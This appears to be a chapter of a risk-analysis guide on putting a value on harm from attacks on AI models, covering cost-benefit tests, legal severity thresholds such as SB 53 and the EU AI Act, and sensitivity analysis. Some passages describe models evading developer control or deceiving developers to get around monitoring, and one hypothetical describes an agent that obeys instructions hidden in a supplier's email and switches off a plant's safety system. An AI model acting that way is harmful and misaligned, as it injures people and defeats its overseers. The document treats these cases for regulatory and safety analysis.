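(€1.0 million − €0.3 million) ÷ (0.2 × €6 million) = 0.58.

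B's cost is therefore not disproportionate. A also passes, because it saves the operator more than it costs. HSE doesn't accept a company's inability to pay as a reason for leaving out a measure, so under this rule the operator should buy both. The operator had to choose between them only because of the budget, so anyone checking an analysis should ask whether the budget is really fixed.

If the cars had room for only one defence, the operator would probably have to choose B under HSE's guidance, which requires the option with the lowest remaining risk unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. If giving up A's larger savings counts as a cost of B, the ratio of cost to safety benefit is €1.7 million ÷ (0.19 × €6 million) = 1.5. HSE normally compares each option with the present situation instead, but even 1.5 would be unlikely to count as gross disproportion. As a rule of thumb, its nuclear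 inspectors have used factors of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones, according to HSE guidance. A factor of 2 has the same effect here as raising the value of a death from €6 million to €12 million.

The checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion could kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is one in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values, including £1.34 million per death, eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. Multiplying that by 10, which HSE treats as about the highest likely factor, means it might be reasonable to spend up to about £93,000.

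HSE also discounts lives more slowly than money. Its 2003 rates are at most 1.5% a year for health and safety benefits and at least 3.5% for costs and savings. At those rates, preventing a death in ten years counts for 86% as much as preventing one today, while saving a euro in ten years counts for 71% as much as saving one today. For benefits in the tenth year, the break-even value between A and B falls from €8.9 million to €7.4 million.

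HSE has no formula for the factor, so one inspector could reasonably choose 2 and another 10. A high factor can also direct money to expensive measures that save few lives. The UK government complained in 2026 that the nuclear industry's caution had led to costly upgrades with no health benefit. HSE defends the factor on the grounds that a bias towards safety partly makes up for imprecise estimates, because a mistake about a large risk can lead to many deaths. This argument is reasonable when the risk is an attack on a trained model, because the frequency of such attacks is so uncertain, but the analyst should still show the range of estimates so that others can see how much of the result comes from the factor.

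HSE expects operators to give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once because it believes society is more averse to them. The London Underground survey doesn't support that belief.

Most cases don't require calculating a ratio. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that inspectors can usually rely on established good practice and reserve cost-benefit analysis for complex, novel or very hazardous situations. But defences for trained models are new, so there may be little good practice to follow.

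The test may soon change for nuclear sites. In 2025 a government taskforce proposed that the question should be "what is proportionate", wording close to a proposal from the law firm Burges Salmon. The government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry and aimed to finish by the end of 2026. But Wangmo (2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*) reports that some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late by September. If "proportionate" came to mean a factor of 1 and an operator compared A and B directly, the ratio of 1.5 would be too high and the operator would choose A at €6 million per death.

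### Options that nothing else beats

An analyst can avoid weights by discarding an option only if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The remaining options are Pareto-optimal, meaning that switching from one to another can improve one criterion only by worsening another.

| Defence | Loss prevented | Deaths prevented | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €2.0 million | 0.01 | Yes |
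| B | €0.3 million | 0.20 | Yes |
| C | €1.5 million | 0.005 | No, A is better on both counts |
| D | €1.0 million | 0.10 | Yes |

An analyst can drop C without taking a view on the value of a life, so this is a good first step. But the list is not enough to choose between A, B and D.

D also shows that the rules can lead to different choices. It beats A only if a death is valued at more than €11.1 million, and B only if a death is valued at less than €7 million. No value satisfies both, so an analyst who adds everything up in euros will never choose D. An operator that has to prevent at least 0.1 deaths a year would choose D because it saves more money than B.

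The list gets longer as the analyst adds criteria. If 100 options had random, unrelated scores, about five would remain with two criteria and about 28 with four. Huang and colleagues' tool for responding to attacks on physical systems faces this problem, as it balances the system's availability against the chances of a successful attack and a severe impact. They run the search many times and prioritize the countermeasures that keep appearing in the best results. This shows which measures are useful under many combinations, but it doesn't determine how much availability is worth giving up for safety.

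### Giving only the break-even value

The analyst could report that B is better if preventing a death is worth more than €8.9 million. Managers then only have to decide whether it is worth more than that, so they don't need to agree on an exact value. Someone who values it at €10 million and someone who values it at €20 million can both support B.

The break-even comparison works best when the break-even value is far from any plausible value of life. Almost everyone would choose B at €300,000 and A at €300 million. At €8.9 million, some official values are higher and others lower, so managers can pick one that supports the choice they already prefer.

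The break-even value also depends on the other estimates, and would rise to €18.9 million if B prevented only 0.1 deaths a year. If B also prevents 0.5 serious injuries a year, and each counts as 0.105 of a death, as in the US transport department's scale, the break-even value falls to €7.0 million. Without such a fraction, a single number is not enough for more than two kinds of harm, and the analyst has to give managers a line on a graph that shows every combination of values at which A and B are equal.

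### Whether deaths and money can be compared at all

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for an exchange rate between money and safety. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. To test for this, suppose a manager cannot say whether option A or option B is better. If they were equally good, a version of A that saved another €10,000 would be better than B. If the manager still cannot say which is better, A and B were not equally good.

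Raz also argues that valuing some things properly involves refusing certain exchanges. Someone who would give up a friend's companionship for enough money doesn't understand friendship. A manager might feel the same way about pricing a pedestrian's life. But the manager is choosing between two defences that each prevent some deaths, not accepting money to let a particular person die. Refusing to compare the defences would not protect anyone.

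Ruth Chang argues in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002) that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal. A version of B that prevented five deaths a year would clearly be better than A, and so comparable with it. That number could then be lowered in small steps to the original B's 0.2. Chang holds that no single small step can make two comparable options incomparable, so A and the original B must also be comparable. She calls such options "on a par". John Broome's explanation is instead that "better than" is a vague term like "bald", with no sharp point at which it starts to apply.

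All three views allow for a range of values in which the manager has no settled answer, so an analyst doesn't have to decide which view is right. Suppose the manager is sure that a death is worth between €5 million and €15 million but cannot narrow it down further. The manager can then settle any choice whose break-even value is outside that range. The break-even value for the choice between A and B is inside it, and reporting a precise €10 million would hide the manager's uncertainty.

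### What a choice reveals

Viscusi and Sunstein's point that every limited safety budget implies a price on life, also a common reply to Raz, is only partly true. The operator's choice gives a bound on that price, not an exact figure. An operator that picks B reveals at most that it values a prevented death at €8.9 million or more, and it might have made the same choice at €9 million or €900 million. An operator that picks A reveals only an upper bound of €8.9 million.

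Even the bound holds only if the operator believed the estimates and based its choice on them alone. If it bought B because a regulator was about to visit, or because its managers chose at random, the choice is no evidence of how they value lives.

Several choices can narrow the range, but only if they are consistent. Suppose the operator picks B in March and in October rejects a measure with a net cost of €200,000 a year that would prevent 0.05 deaths. The first choice implies that preventing a death is worth at least €8.9 million and the second that it is worth at most €4 million, so no single value explains both. The managers may have changed, or money may have been tighter in October. The managers may also care more about pedestrians than about passengers, or have made a mistake.

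Such choices don't prove that the operator has a hidden rate, but they can prevent fewer deaths than the same money could have prevented elsewhere. In March, the operator gave up €1.7 million to prevent 0.19 deaths. If enough measures like the one it rejected in October were available, the same money would have prevented about 0.43. An operator therefore has a practical reason to use one rate for all its decisions, even if Raz is right that nothing makes that rate the correct one.

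## Setting the level of harm that counts as severe

Legislators and AI companies often set one threshold for casualties and another for financial damage, and count harm as severe if it passes either. This way they don't have to decide how many injuries equal a million dollars.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) regulates companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, so it is very unlikely to cover a car's perception model.

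Its main term is "catastrophic risk". This means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's work on such a model will contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to over $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
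- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion, compared with 50 deaths or $1 billion in California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This summary omits serious injuries, which also count towards California's 50. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment then replaced New York's definition with California's. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), matches California's SB 53 almost word for word. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE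 Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both laws also require developers to report a "critical safety incident", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Harm from a catastrophic risk is one kind of critical safety incident, but two others have no minimum number of victims. One is when somebody accesses, changes or copies a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without authorisation and this results in "death or bodily injury". The other is when loss of control of the model has the same result. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, even if it harms nobody.

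The rule about weights is the clearest reference in either law to attacks on AI systems. It covers an intruder who edits a model directly, but not prompt injection, which leaves the weights unchanged. Data poisoning is a borderline case because the attacker changes the weights only indirectly, through the developer's own training.

### European rules

The EU AI Act has a much lower threshold. Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

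- "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health"
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
- "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights"
- "serious harm to property or the environment".

Under the EU AI Act, one death is enough to make an incident serious, and the definition sets no monetary threshold. It also doesn't specify a cause, so an attack on an AI system can qualify. The wording fits less easily when someone causes harm with a system that is working as intended. The act leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle-approval rules, so its duty to report serious incidents doesn't generally apply to driverless cars.

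The NIS2 directive covers the cybersecurity of organisations in important sectors, whether or not they use AI. Under Article 23, an incident is significant if it has caused or could cause "severe operational disruption of the services or financial loss for the entity concerned". It is also significant if it has caused or could cause "considerable material or non-material damage" to other people or organisations.

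A 2024 European Commission regulation (2024/2690) adds numerical thresholds for certain digital businesses, including cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces and search engines. An incident at one of these businesses is significant if it causes or could cause any of several harms, including a person's death, "considerable damage to a natural person's health", or a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

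NIS2 would apply if an intruder poisoned a model on a covered company's servers, because the directive defines an incident as any event that compromises data or services. Stickers placed on a road sign to fool a model are harder to classify because the attacker never touches the company's systems.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says that it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

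OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, sets a much lower threshold. Its definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damage or losses in a single incident. These figures come from SB 53, but the law counts serious injuries as well as deaths, and the framework mentions only deaths. An analyst who copied the framework's threshold could therefore miss an attack that seriously injured 60 people but killed nobody.

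The higher threshold may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in August. In September, OpenAI was still using the severe-harm test to justify releasing its Astra model.

| Threshold | People | Money or property | Attacks on AI systems | Harm done with AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
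| SB 53 and RAISE, catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | Only if the model then does one of the three listed things | Yes |
| SB 53 and RAISE, weights or loss of control | One killed or injured | None | Yes, if the attacker reaches the weights | Yes, if control is lost |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | One killed or seriously harmed | "Serious harm", no figure | Yes | If the system malfunctions or has an incident |
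| NIS2 figures for digital businesses | One killed or considerably harmed | Over €500,000 or 5% of turnover | Yes, if they compromise data or services | If the victim is a covered business |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Indirectly, through security against theft | Yes |

### Why the ratios are not prices

Dividing the money threshold by the number of people gives an implied ratio. For SB 53 it is

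$1 billion ÷ 50 = $20 million per person.

That figure is close to the US government's value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, but the other thresholds suggest that the match isn't deliberate. An earlier draft of SB 53, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, set the limit at 100 people or $1 billion, which gives $10 million per person. By September 2025, according to another Assembly analysis, legislators had lowered the number of people to 50 and left the sum unchanged, which doubled the ratio to $20 million.

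| Threshold | Implied ratio per person |
|---|---|
| Draft of SB 53 | $10 million |
| SB 53 and RAISE | $20 million |
| OpenAI, severe harm | About $100 million |
| NIS2 figures for digital businesses | €500,000 or less |

OpenAI's ratio is rough because its threshold has no exact numbers. If "thousands" means 3,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $300 billion, the ratio is $100 million, but other readings give ratios from $11 million to $900 million. The European ratio depends on company size. A cloud provider with a turnover of €2 million reaches the financial threshold at €100,000, so its implied ratio is €100,000 per death, though a death doesn't matter less when a small company causes it.

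These thresholds determine when somebody has a duty to act. Under SB 53, a large developer has to assess catastrophic risks, publish a plan for managing them and report incidents. The law doesn't require it to pay $20 million per victim or to spend that much on preventing each death. A regulator might choose a low threshold simply because reports are easy to file and it wants many of them.

The threshold for the number of people harmed also counts a serious injury the same as a death. At the US transport department's values, 51 deaths are valued at $724 million and 51 serious injuries at $76 million, yet both pass the threshold. Neither state law defines "serious injury", so the $76 million figure assumes grade 3 on the scale that crash researchers use.

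### An attack that falls between the thresholds

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent built on a very large model maintains software for a chemical company. An attacker hides instructions in a supplier's email. With no human supervising it, the agent breaks into the plant's safety system and switches it off. The resulting explosion seriously injures 40 people and causes $900 million of damage.

The agent's cyberattack is the kind of conduct SB 53 describes, but the harm is below both thresholds. The table compares this outcome with two other outcomes of the same attack, valuing a serious injury at the US figure of $1.49 million.

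| Outcome | More than 50 people? | More than $1 billion? | Total value of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 serious injuries, no damage | Yes | No | $76 million |
| No injuries, $1.01 billion of damage | No | Yes | $1.01 billion |
| 40 serious injuries, $900 million of damage | No | No | $960 million |

The last outcome does about 13 times as much harm as the first but is the only one that passes neither threshold. Taking the highest of several impact ratings has the same weakness.

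A legislator could cover some events that fall short of both thresholds by adding up the share of each threshold that an event reaches. The explosion reaches 80% of the threshold for people and 90% of the threshold for money. These add up to 170%, which is over 100%, so it would count as catastrophic. But under that rule, one more injured person would make up for exactly $20 million less damage. The ratio between the thresholds would then be a trade-off weight between injuries and money, which the legislator used "or" to avoid.

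The explosion might still have to be reported. Under SB 53, any bodily injury is enough if the explosion counts as a "loss of control", which the law doesn't define. Under the EU AI Act, one serious injury would make it a serious incident.

SB 53 also defines a catastrophic *risk*, so the developer has to consider what could happen as well as what did. If the same attack on a busier day would foreseeably injure 60 people, the developer may have a catastrophic risk to manage. Uncertain damage may also create such a risk. Suppose an analyst's median damage estimate before the attack is $900 million, with a 90% interval from about $400 million to $2 billion. Assuming a lognormal distribution, there is a 42% chance that the damage exceeds $1 billion. The law doesn't specify how likely an outcome must be to count as "material", so the analyst should report the probability of passing each threshold.

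The "single incident" requirement also leaves open whether harms with a common cause should be counted together. If one sabotaged update causes ten explosions in ten cities, each seriously injuring ten people, the 100 injuries pass the threshold only if the explosions count as one incident. This matters especially for trained models, because copies of a model share the same flaws.

### The Cyber Monitoring Centre scale

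Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC) grades the severity of cyber events after they happen. Figures from insurance and cybersecurity set it up, and it began publishing its scale in February 2025. Insurers need a common definition of a large cyber event because some contracts treat such events differently. According to SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*, legal uncertainty over those contracts is one of the problems the CMC hopes to solve.

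The centre assigns a category from 1 to 5 using a grid with two measurements. According to IT Brew (2025), one is the number of organisations that lose at least £1,000 in their UK operations. The other is their total financial loss, which includes business interruption, incident response and extortion but excludes regulatory fines and apology payments.

Category 5, the top category, requires an attack to affect more than 136,000 organisations and cost more than £5 billion. On this description, an attack that cost one company £6 billion would not qualify. Requiring both conditions suits an insurer, whose main worry is many customers claiming at once, better than it suits a safety regulator.

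Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, chairs the Cyber Monitoring Centre's technical committee, which assesses each event within 30 days, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*. That article describes the second measurement as the number of citizens affected, but the Cyber Monitoring Centre's own definition counts organisations.

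| Event | Category | Reported impact |
|---|---|---|
| Hack of the MOVEit file-transfer software, 2023 | 1 | Limited in the UK |
| Ransomware attack on the medical laboratory firm Synnovis, 2024 | 2 | £100 million to £1 billion, less than 0.1% of organisations |
| Faulty CrowdStrike software update, 2024 | 3 | Worldwide disruption to Windows computers |
| Attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op, 2025 | 2 | £270 million to £440 million |
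| Attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | 3 | About £1.9 billion, over 5,000 organisations |

The first three ratings are retrospective because the events happened before the centre opened. SC Media's *New cyberattack severity classification scale unveiled by UK org* reports the rating for MOVEit, and Computer Weekly reports those for Synnovis and CrowdStrike. The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, so the scale measures disruption whether or not anyone intended it.

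Published summaries of the lower categories differ slightly. SCL says that category 1 starts at £100 million, while Synnovis was in category 2 with a loss of £100 million or more and the smallest reported share of organisations. An analyst classifying a new event should use the centre's own grid.

Neither axis measures harm to people, so the Synnovis attack would have been in category 2 even if nobody had been hurt. The attack delayed operations and caused blood shortages in London. Trend Micro notes that at least two patients suffered long-term or permanent damage to their health. King's College Hospital later found that the attack had caused a long wait for a blood test result, which contributed to a patient's death.

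The exploding chemical plant would fall in the same band as Synnovis, because its damage is worth about £700 million. The 40 injuries would count only through any costs they added. An attack that killed 60 people but cost £50 million might not reach category 1.

The National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, has a separate six-level scale that does mention deaths. Its top level is for attacks that disrupt essential services for a sustained period or affect national security, and that also lead to severe economic or social consequences or to "loss of life". One death can therefore be enough if the attack meets the first condition, but a hacked car that killed a pedestrian would probably not meet it. The two British scales can give very different grades to the same event, so the term "category 2 attack" is ambiguous without the name of the scale.

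### Budgets for expected harm

Many AI companies base their strictest duties on what a model can do rather than on how much harm it is likely to cause. For example, OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Constantin reports that OpenAI now also requires a new form of monitoring for certain training on all models above a set level of capability, regardless of the expected harm from a particular model. The monitoring uses about 20% more computing power.

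Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that capability is only the source of a risk. The harm also depends on who uses the model, how often and against whom. For cyberattacks, they multiply four factors:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose 20 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success causes $2 million of damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year. A new AI model raises the attempts to 15 per group and the success rate to 8%, which increases the expected harm to $48 million. The model adds $28 million a year, which would exceed a budget of $25 million for added harm. With only ten groups, the same model would add $14 million and stay within the budget, even though its capabilities would be identical.

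Murray and colleagues measure harm from cyberattacks in US dollars a year and leave the unit open for other kinds of risk. Their method estimates the harm people do with AI. An analyst could apply it to attacks on a trained model by keeping its four factors, but would need to estimate them for evasion, poisoning and other such attacks.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a budget that a monitoring system checks continuously while an AI system is running. They define risk as expected harm, which works like an expected annual loss except that a function L gives the size of each harm. They divide the risk roughly among the AI system's data, hardware and model, and give each part a budget. The AI system passes if the sum of the three risks is no larger than the sum of the three budgets.

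For a hire-car fleet with a total budget of €500,000 a year, the figures might be:

| Part | Budget | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €150,000 | €200,000 |
| Hardware | €50,000 | €20,000 |
| Model | €300,000 | €250,000 |
| **Total** | **€500,000** | **€470,000** |

The fleet passes even though the risk from its data is a third over budget. An operator that wants to catch poisoning early should therefore check each part as well as the total.

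CENTRY has no fixed unit of harm. The function L has to combine the type and severity of harm, the number of people and systems affected, and how fast the effects could spread. Banerjee and Raju leave the user to define L and set the budgets for each field. CENTRY infers a risk rating for each part from the system's behaviour instead of observing the harm directly, so somebody has to calibrate the ratings before they can be converted into euros or injuries.

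L therefore still contains an exchange rate between people and money. Suppose the fleet's €470,000 consists of €170,000 of damage and 0.05 expected deaths at €6 million each. At €13 million per death, the same risk comes to €820,000 and the fleet fails. A budget catches cases like the chemical plant, because every injury and every euro counts towards the total, but it requires setting an exchange rate, which a definition using "or" avoids.

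Some limits count events rather than money. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. For 200 cars that each drive 12 hours a day, that rate would allow one such failure in about 1,140 years. But this kind of limit treats a crash that kills one person the same as a crash that kills 40. Murray and colleagues also describe a proposal by Wisakanto and co-authors that grades severity in levels from marginal to globally catastrophic and combines them with bands of likelihood. This needs less precise estimates, but the levels cannot be added up and compared with a budget.

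A budget for expected harm can hide rare disasters because it treats them like steady losses with the same average. Murray and colleagues' method can also estimate points on a loss exceedance curve, such as "a 5% chance of more than $1 billion of damage in a year". A regulator could set one limit in that form for deaths and another for money. This would resemble SB 53 with probabilities added, and it would not need an exchange rate between deaths and money.

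Budgets and probability limits both require estimates that are hard to make. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm caused with AI, so they rely on experts and test whether language models can help. If the experts' estimates for a system run from $5 million to $50 million a year, a $25 million budget doesn't determine whether the system is safe enough to use. A capability threshold is easier to test, which is a good reason to keep one until the estimates improve.

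## Testing how far the result depends on the values chosen

An estimate of harm can be uncertain because nobody knows what an attack would do, or because people disagree about how bad the result would be. More data can help an analyst who doesn't know how many people a hacked forklift would injure, because that is a question of fact. A manager who can't decide whether preventing a death is worth €6 million or €13 million is uncertain about a value and has to choose one.

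### Facts and values

Factual uncertainty covers matters such as how many people an attack hurts and how long an outage lasts. *A guide to Value of Information methods for prioritising research* (2019) calls such gaps in knowledge "epistemic" and notes that more data can in principle reduce them. The analyst can describe them with probabilities, as in the earlier example of fitting a curve to an expert's range of losses.

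*Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating, and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty in Climate Decision Making* (Morgan, Dowlatabadi and colleagues, 2009) argues that only quantities someone could in principle measure should be given probabilities. The value of life used in a decision is whatever the decision-maker considers appropriate, so it has no true value to measure. The paper recommends that a decision-maker who is unsure which value to use try several and see whether the decision changes.

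Morgan and colleagues mention that Cyert and DeGroot treated a decision-maker's own values as uncertain quantities. This makes sense for a manager who expects to settle on a value after more thought. It works less well for a group. If half the managers favour €2 million per death and half favour €13 million, the average of €7.5 million is a value none of them holds.

The same number can involve both kinds of uncertainty. A survey can estimate how much a city's residents would pay for a small cut in risk, which is a fact about them. But an operator still has to choose whether to use that figure or a national one, and surveying more people would not settle that choice.

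### A range for each stated value

Suppose attackers can mislead the trained model that steers forklifts in a warehouse. An attack stops work, at a cost of €40,000 a day, and may kill someone. The analyst has three uncertain facts to estimate (all figures are invented):

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks per year | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Days of outage per attack | 5 | 10 | 30 |
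| Expected deaths per attack | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The expected annual harm is

attacks × (days × €40,000 + deaths × value per death).

The analyst gives each central figure a probability of 50% and each low or high figure 25%, and assumes that the three inputs are independent. There are 27 combinations. Working through all of them for three values per death gives these results:

| Value per death | Average annual harm | 90% range | Average saving from a defence that prevents 80% of the harm |
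|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million | €149,000 | €40,000–€496,000 | €119,000 |
| €6 million | €198,000 | €52,000–€528,000 | €158,000 |
| €13 million | €285,000 | €85,000–€680,000 | €228,000 |

If the defence costs €140,000 a year, it is worth buying when a death is valued at €6 million or €13 million, but not at €2 million. The break-even value is about €4.1 million. Better data on outages would narrow the ranges, but it would not show which value per death to use.

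The analyst could instead give each value per death a one-in-three chance and report a single average of €210,000. Readers then could not tell how much of the range came from ignorance about attacks and how much from disagreement about the value of a life. A manager who rejected the €13 million figure also could not remove it from the average.

Public bodies have reported results under several values. DG Environment, the European Commission's environment department, set best, upper and lower estimates for the value of preventing a death because the research behind the values was uncertain, so its range partly reflects uncertainty about facts. France Stratégie (2022), a French government policy institute, valued a year of life lost to illness at €131,000. It then halved the intangible costs as a test and printed the second result in brackets beside the first. This format is easy to read, but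 it shows only whether a measure is still worthwhile at a lower value, not whether a rejected measure would pass at a higher one.

### Changing one input at a time

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when its inputs change. The simplest and most common method, according to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), is to change one input and leave the others alone. With every input at its central figure and €6 million per death, the warehouse's expected annual harm is €140,000. Changing one input at a time gives:

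| Input changed | Harm at the low figure | Harm at the high figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | €70,000 | €280,000 | €210,000 |
| Days of outage | €100,000 | €300,000 | €200,000 |
| Value per death (€2m or €13m) | €100,000 | €210,000 | €110,000 |
| Expected deaths | €104,000 | €200,000 | €96,000 |

Analysts often draw these differences as a tornado diagram, a chart of horizontal bars with the widest at the top. The bar for the value per death should have its own colour or chart, because its length depends on which values the analyst chose to test, whereas the other bars show what the analyst doesn't know.

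A tornado diagram can't show that a relationship is nonlinear. Suppose a customer cancels a €1 million contract if an outage lasts more than 20 days. Testing 5 days and 30 days produces a wide bar but doesn't show that the extra loss occurs all at once on day 21. A spider diagram, which plots several points for each input, would show the jump. This matters to the operator because a backup that gets the warehouse running by day 20 would save the contract.

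*Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025) points out that changing one input at a time also misses what happens when several inputs are bad together. If attacks, outage and deaths are all at their high figures, the annual harm is €720,000. Adding the three separate increases to the starting figure gives only €500,000, because it leaves out how more frequent attacks multiply the cost of longer outages and extra deaths.

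*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) uses a cube to illustrate the problem with changing one input at a time. Each dimension of the cube represents one of three inputs. An analyst who starts at the centre and changes one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the tested points lie within the largest ball that fits inside the cube, which fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the equivalent ball fills less than 0.25% of the space. Changing one input at a time is adequate only if the model is linear, and a model that multiplies frequency by impact is nonlinear.

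The share of the space left out can exaggerate the danger, because some corners are very unlikely. In the warehouse, the chance that all three inputs are high is one in 64 if they are independent. They may not be, because a skilled attacker might succeed more often, cause longer outages and put more people at risk. If the three inputs always rose and fell together, the chance of the worst corner would be one in four, and the average annual harm at €6 million per death would rise from €198,000 to €258,000.

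### Changing all the inputs together

A joint, or global, sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once to measure how much each contributes to the spread of results. A common measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For each input, the analyst calculates how much of the variance would disappear, on average, if that input were known exactly.

| | At €6 million per death | At €13 million per death |
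|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 45% | 51% |
| Days of outage | 37% | 20% |
| Expected deaths | 7% | 19% |
| Combinations of inputs | 10% | 9% |

If a death is valued at €6 million, an analyst who wants a more precise total should study attack frequency and outages. At €13 million, learning about deaths is nearly as useful as learning about outages. Because the chosen value affects which facts seem worth investigating, the analyst should repeat the joint analysis for each stated value.

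Using only the central figures understates the harm, as using the median loss did in the earlier example. It gives €140,000 a year instead of the average of €198,000. The defence would then appear to save €112,000, which is less than it costs.

### What finding out is worth

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs affect the result. It doesn't show whether learning more about them is worth the cost, since the result can change a lot without changing the decision. Analysts calculate the value of information to find that out.

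Suppose a defence costs €1 million. There is a 70% chance that it prevents a loss of €0.2 million and a 30% chance that it prevents a loss of €4 million. On average it prevents

0.7 × €0.2 million + 0.3 × €4 million = €1.34 million,

so buying it gains €0.34 million. If the operator could learn the truth first, it would buy the defence only when the larger loss was coming. It would gain €3 million with a probability of 0.3 and nothing otherwise, an average of €0.9 million. Knowing the truth is therefore worth at most

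€0.9 million − €0.34 million = €0.56 million.

*Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) gives the general formula. If f(d, x) is the gain from decision d when the facts are x, the expected value of perfect information is

E[max over d of f(d, x)] − max over d of E[f(d, x)],

where E means the average over the possible facts. The left-hand term is the average gain when the operator chooses after learning the facts, and the right-hand term is the gain from the best single choice made without them. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) notes that the result can never be negative, because the operator can always ignore what it learns. The cost of getting the information then has to come off.

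Real investigations are seldom perfect. *Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems* (2024) distinguishes perfect information from the imperfect kind that a measurement usually provides. Say the operator can hire a team to stage a mock attack, and the team identifies the true size of the loss 80% of the time. The operator would buy the defence only if the team predicted a large loss. Its average gain would be

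0.3 × 0.8 × €3 million − 0.7 × 0.2 × €0.8 million = €0.608 million,

which makes the exercise worth up to €268,000. If the team were right only 60% of the time, the exercise would be worth nothing. Even after a prediction of a small loss, buying the defence would still gain a little on average, so the operator would buy it whatever the team found.

Useful information can make people less certain. When the 80% team predicts a large loss, the probability of one rises from 30% to 63%, which is closer to an even chance. The operator is less sure of the outcome but makes a better decision. Morgan and colleagues describe a similar result from a study in which researchers asked climate scientists to design a 15-year research programme costing $1 billion a year, and then to predict how it would affect their own uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Fifteen of them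 gave a chance of between 8% and 40% that their uncertainty would grow by more than a quarter.

How much factual information is worth also depends on values. In the earlier choice between two defences for a hire-car fleet, defence A saves €2.0 million and prevents 0.01 deaths a year, while defence B saves €0.3 million and prevents 0.20. Suppose B actually prevents either 0.1 or 0.3 deaths a year, with equal probability, and road tests could show which.

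| Value per death | Choice without the tests | Most the tests are worth, per year |
|---|---|---|
| €2 million | A | 0 |
| €6 million | A | €20,000 |
| €13 million | B | €265,000 |
| €30 million | B | 0 |

If the value per death is set at €2 million, A is better whatever the tests show, and at €30 million B is. The tests are most useful to managers whose value is in between. If the managers disagree about the value, they should discuss it before paying for the tests, since they may find that they don't need the tests.

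Morgan and colleagues use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where experts can't agree on the probabilities. They recommend comparing the options under several plausible sets of probabilities and looking for one that does reasonably well under all of them, or one that the decision-maker can change later. Suppose one expert expects 0.1 attacks a year on the warehouse and another expects 0.4. If each death is valued at €6 million, the €140,000 defence would save €70,000 a year under the first estimate and €282,000 under the second. The operator could lease the defence for a year and record attempted attacks before committing to it.

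### SaferAI's estimates of harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate such quantities for nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December by the research organisation SaferAI. None of the nine is an attack on a trained model, so the study's totals do not apply to poisoning or evasion. But the study is useful evidence of how well people can estimate impact from little data.

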